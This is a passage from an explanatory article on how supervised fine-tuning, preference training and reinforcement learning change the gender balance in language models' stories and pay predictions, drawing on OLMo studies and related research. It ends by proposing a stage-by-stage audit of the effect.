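| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with answers a computer can check | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Each stage raised the odds that a person would be a woman, but the stereotypes remained. Across all stages, the odds that a carpenter was a woman were less than a hundredth of the odds for an artist, while the odds for a secretary were eight times those for an artist. If women were 10% of the people in some job in the base model's output, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise their share to only about 26%.

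At least part of the skew towards women existed before post-training. The base model gave women a larger share than labour statistics do in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers considered before choosing 15 for the main test.

The researchers looked for a simple cause in the 2.1 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumbered male words by 7.7%, but most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. If the model had only copied the ratio of female to male words, the odds would have risen by a factor of about 1.08, far less than the observed 2.31. The examples may still have caused the bias, because a few thousand stories about women could affect a model's storytelling more than millions of pronouns in other kinds of text.

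The numbers rise after fine-tuning, but the confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily, which weakens the evidence for an increase. The base model also needed a differently worded prompt, which could explain part of the difference between it and the later stages.

Another experiment in the study is closer to audits of grades and pay, where the prompt usually reveals the person's gender. The researchers specified the gender and measured how positive each story was. The base model's stories about women and men did not differ significantly. Post-training made the stories less positive, by 1.35 to 1.63 standard deviations for men but only 0.89 to 1.23 for women. The resulting difference in tone favoured women and resembles the warmer comments that other models wrote on girls' essays.

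### An earlier model with a different starting point

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied an older OLMo model, starting with its training text. The researchers took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model wrote about women even less often than the training text did.

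After post-training, the model over-represented women in most occupations. In protective services, such as policing, the split between women and men went from 38 percentage points away from even to almost exactly even. In healthcare support, it went from 2 points away from even to 37 points away. Adding women everywhere balanced some male-dominated jobs but made some balanced jobs heavily female. Manual jobs remained the least female.

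As with OLMo 3, word counts in the fine-tuning examples can't explain the change, since 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male. The preference-training data are a better clue. The male surplus was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones and less likely to give answers like the rejected ones, so a model can learn to write more about women even if both sets have a male surplus.

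Post-training shifted both OLMo models towards women. Before it, the older model wrote about too few women compared with the real workforce, and the newer one about too many. One possible reason for this difference is that newer training text includes more writing by chatbots that already favoured female characters, though neither study tested this. *Guilt by Association* (2026) also found a female lean in four other base models, which all became slightly more likely to produce female words when tested with 21 concepts that have no gender stereotype. *SPAGBias* (2026), by contrast, found that the Llama 3 base model associated all the tested places with men, while the post-trained version associated some with women.

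All of these before-and-after comparisons measure something different from a pay audit. They estimate how often a model chooses a woman for a given job or place, whereas an audit asks how much the model would pay someone it already knows is a woman:

- story studies: P(woman | job)
- pay audits: E(pay | woman, job) − E(pay | man, job)

How often a model portrays engineers as women can change without changing the pay gap it predicts, and vice versa. For example, post-training could make every engineer in a model's stories a woman, and the model could still predict lower pay for female engineers than for male ones.

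### Does post-training overcorrect?

The overcorrection hypothesis is that post-training shifts models towards women, and past the real figures, because of attempts to remove bias. The OLMo studies support the claim that post-training shifts models towards women, for assumed gender. Post-training moved the older model past the real figures, but OLMo 3 had passed them before post-training began. There is little evidence that attempts to remove bias caused the shift.

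Chen and colleagues based their case for overcorrection on a comparison with GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training and made 82% of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL also dates from 2019, is much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text. Any of these differences could also have changed the share of characters who were men.

Reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the language model learns to give better ones, do not consistently favour women. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 and found that six leaned towards men, four towards women and six neither way. If developers' efforts to be fair generally favoured women, reward models should show a more consistent lean towards them.

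*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found a reward model that seems to favour men. It scored the same answer higher in 73.8% of comparisons when the prompt said "male" instead of "female". But training compares different answers to the same prompt, so a bonus for every answer to a man would cancel out. A smaller part of the bonus would remain because it depends on the answer. Answers that a model had written for a man scored relatively better with the male prompt, and answers written for a woman scored relatively better with the female prompt. Training with this reward model could therefore teach a model to answer women and men differently, without consistently favouring either.

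Instructing a model to be balanced can make it overcorrect. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for "diverse and balanced representation across genders", seven of the eight models went too far towards women, and GPT-5.1's correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Post-training with a similar aim could have a similar effect, but this experiment changed only the prompt.

Post-training can also make a model favour women by accident. The exception in that experiment was UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model that was also the only one to shift towards women when it generated media without special instructions. Its developers had trained it on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. The subject of those conversations is a more likely explanation than an attempt to correct bias.

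### Equal averages can hide an effect

A model may still treat gender as relevant when its outputs show little or no gender gap, so a small gap doesn't show that post-training has removed a bias. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 invent 114 people in the style of census records, with details such as sex, marital status, occupation and income. The median income was the same for women and men. They then changed only each person's sex and had the model rewrite the rest of the record.

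Normally, a rewritten record would also differ by chance. To prevent this, the researchers reused the random numbers behind the original record. At each step, their method picks:

next word = the word with the highest value of (log probability + random number)

Because the random numbers stayed the same, a different income can only come from the changed sex or from details that changed because of it. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when the researchers changed their sex to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when it was changed to male. This happened whether details such as occupation were kept fixed or allowed to change. The records contained no names, so names can't explain the result. The similar flattening in van der Linden's invented workers might therefore also hide an effect of gender.

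Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared three small models' internal numbers for sentences by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") with those for sentences by beginners. They used the average difference as a direction representing expertise. In a hiring test, pushing the smallest model's internal numbers in this direction raised the share of candidates it hired from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%.

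The researchers found that a user's background could change this internal measure of expertise even when the difficulty of the model's answers stayed the same. The evidence for gender is weak, because differences by gender and race were not significant, according to a note on their main chart. Income had a clearer effect: the models wrote at a different level for users who described themselves as high-income or low-income. This is another reason for auditors of predicted grades and wages to match names for social class.

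### The experiment still missing

The missing experiment is to ask a model the same questions about grades and wages at every stage of training, along with direct questions about the real statistics, such as the average pay of women and men in the same job. Comparing the two sets of answers would separate what the model has learned about the groups from what it applies to a person.

*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial template. It pairs direct questions about 19 American statistics, including weekly income and education, with scenarios about invented people. For example, a direct question asks whether men or women have the higher weekly income, while a scenario asks a teacher to judge which of four pupils is most likely to qualify for university. The direct questions ask only which group is higher or lower, so researchers would need to ask for amounts to compare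 the answers with real pay gaps.

OLMo 3 would be a good model to test because every stage of its training is public. The model from each stage should complete the same unfinished sentences, such as "Emily Walker works as a research assistant and her hourly pay is $", so that an effect of wording isn't mistaken for an effect of training. The test should include several lists of names matched for age, class and popularity, as well as explicit statements of gender.

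Suppose that such a test gave these pay gaps:

| Stage | Gap in answers about women and men in general | Gap in predictions for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15% | −9% |
| After post-training | −16% | −1% |

The model's knowledge of the pay gap has barely changed, but the gap in its predictions has shrunk by 8 points. This would mean that post-training changed how the model applies its knowledge. If both gaps had shrunk, post-training might have changed the knowledge itself. If the base model had already predicted −1%, post-training would not have flattened the gap.

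To separate facts from stereotypes, the questions should cover outcomes where the two differ. In maths, for example, girls get higher grades but boys get higher PISA scores. A model that uses the facts should get the direction of both gaps right, while one that has learned only that boys are better at maths should favour boys in both. Post-training that favours girls would shift both predictions towards girls.

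Finding the training stage responsible would still not identify which examples caused the change. To identify them, researchers would have to repeat the stage without some of the examples, such as stories about women or preference pairs that mention gender, and ask the retrained model the same questions.
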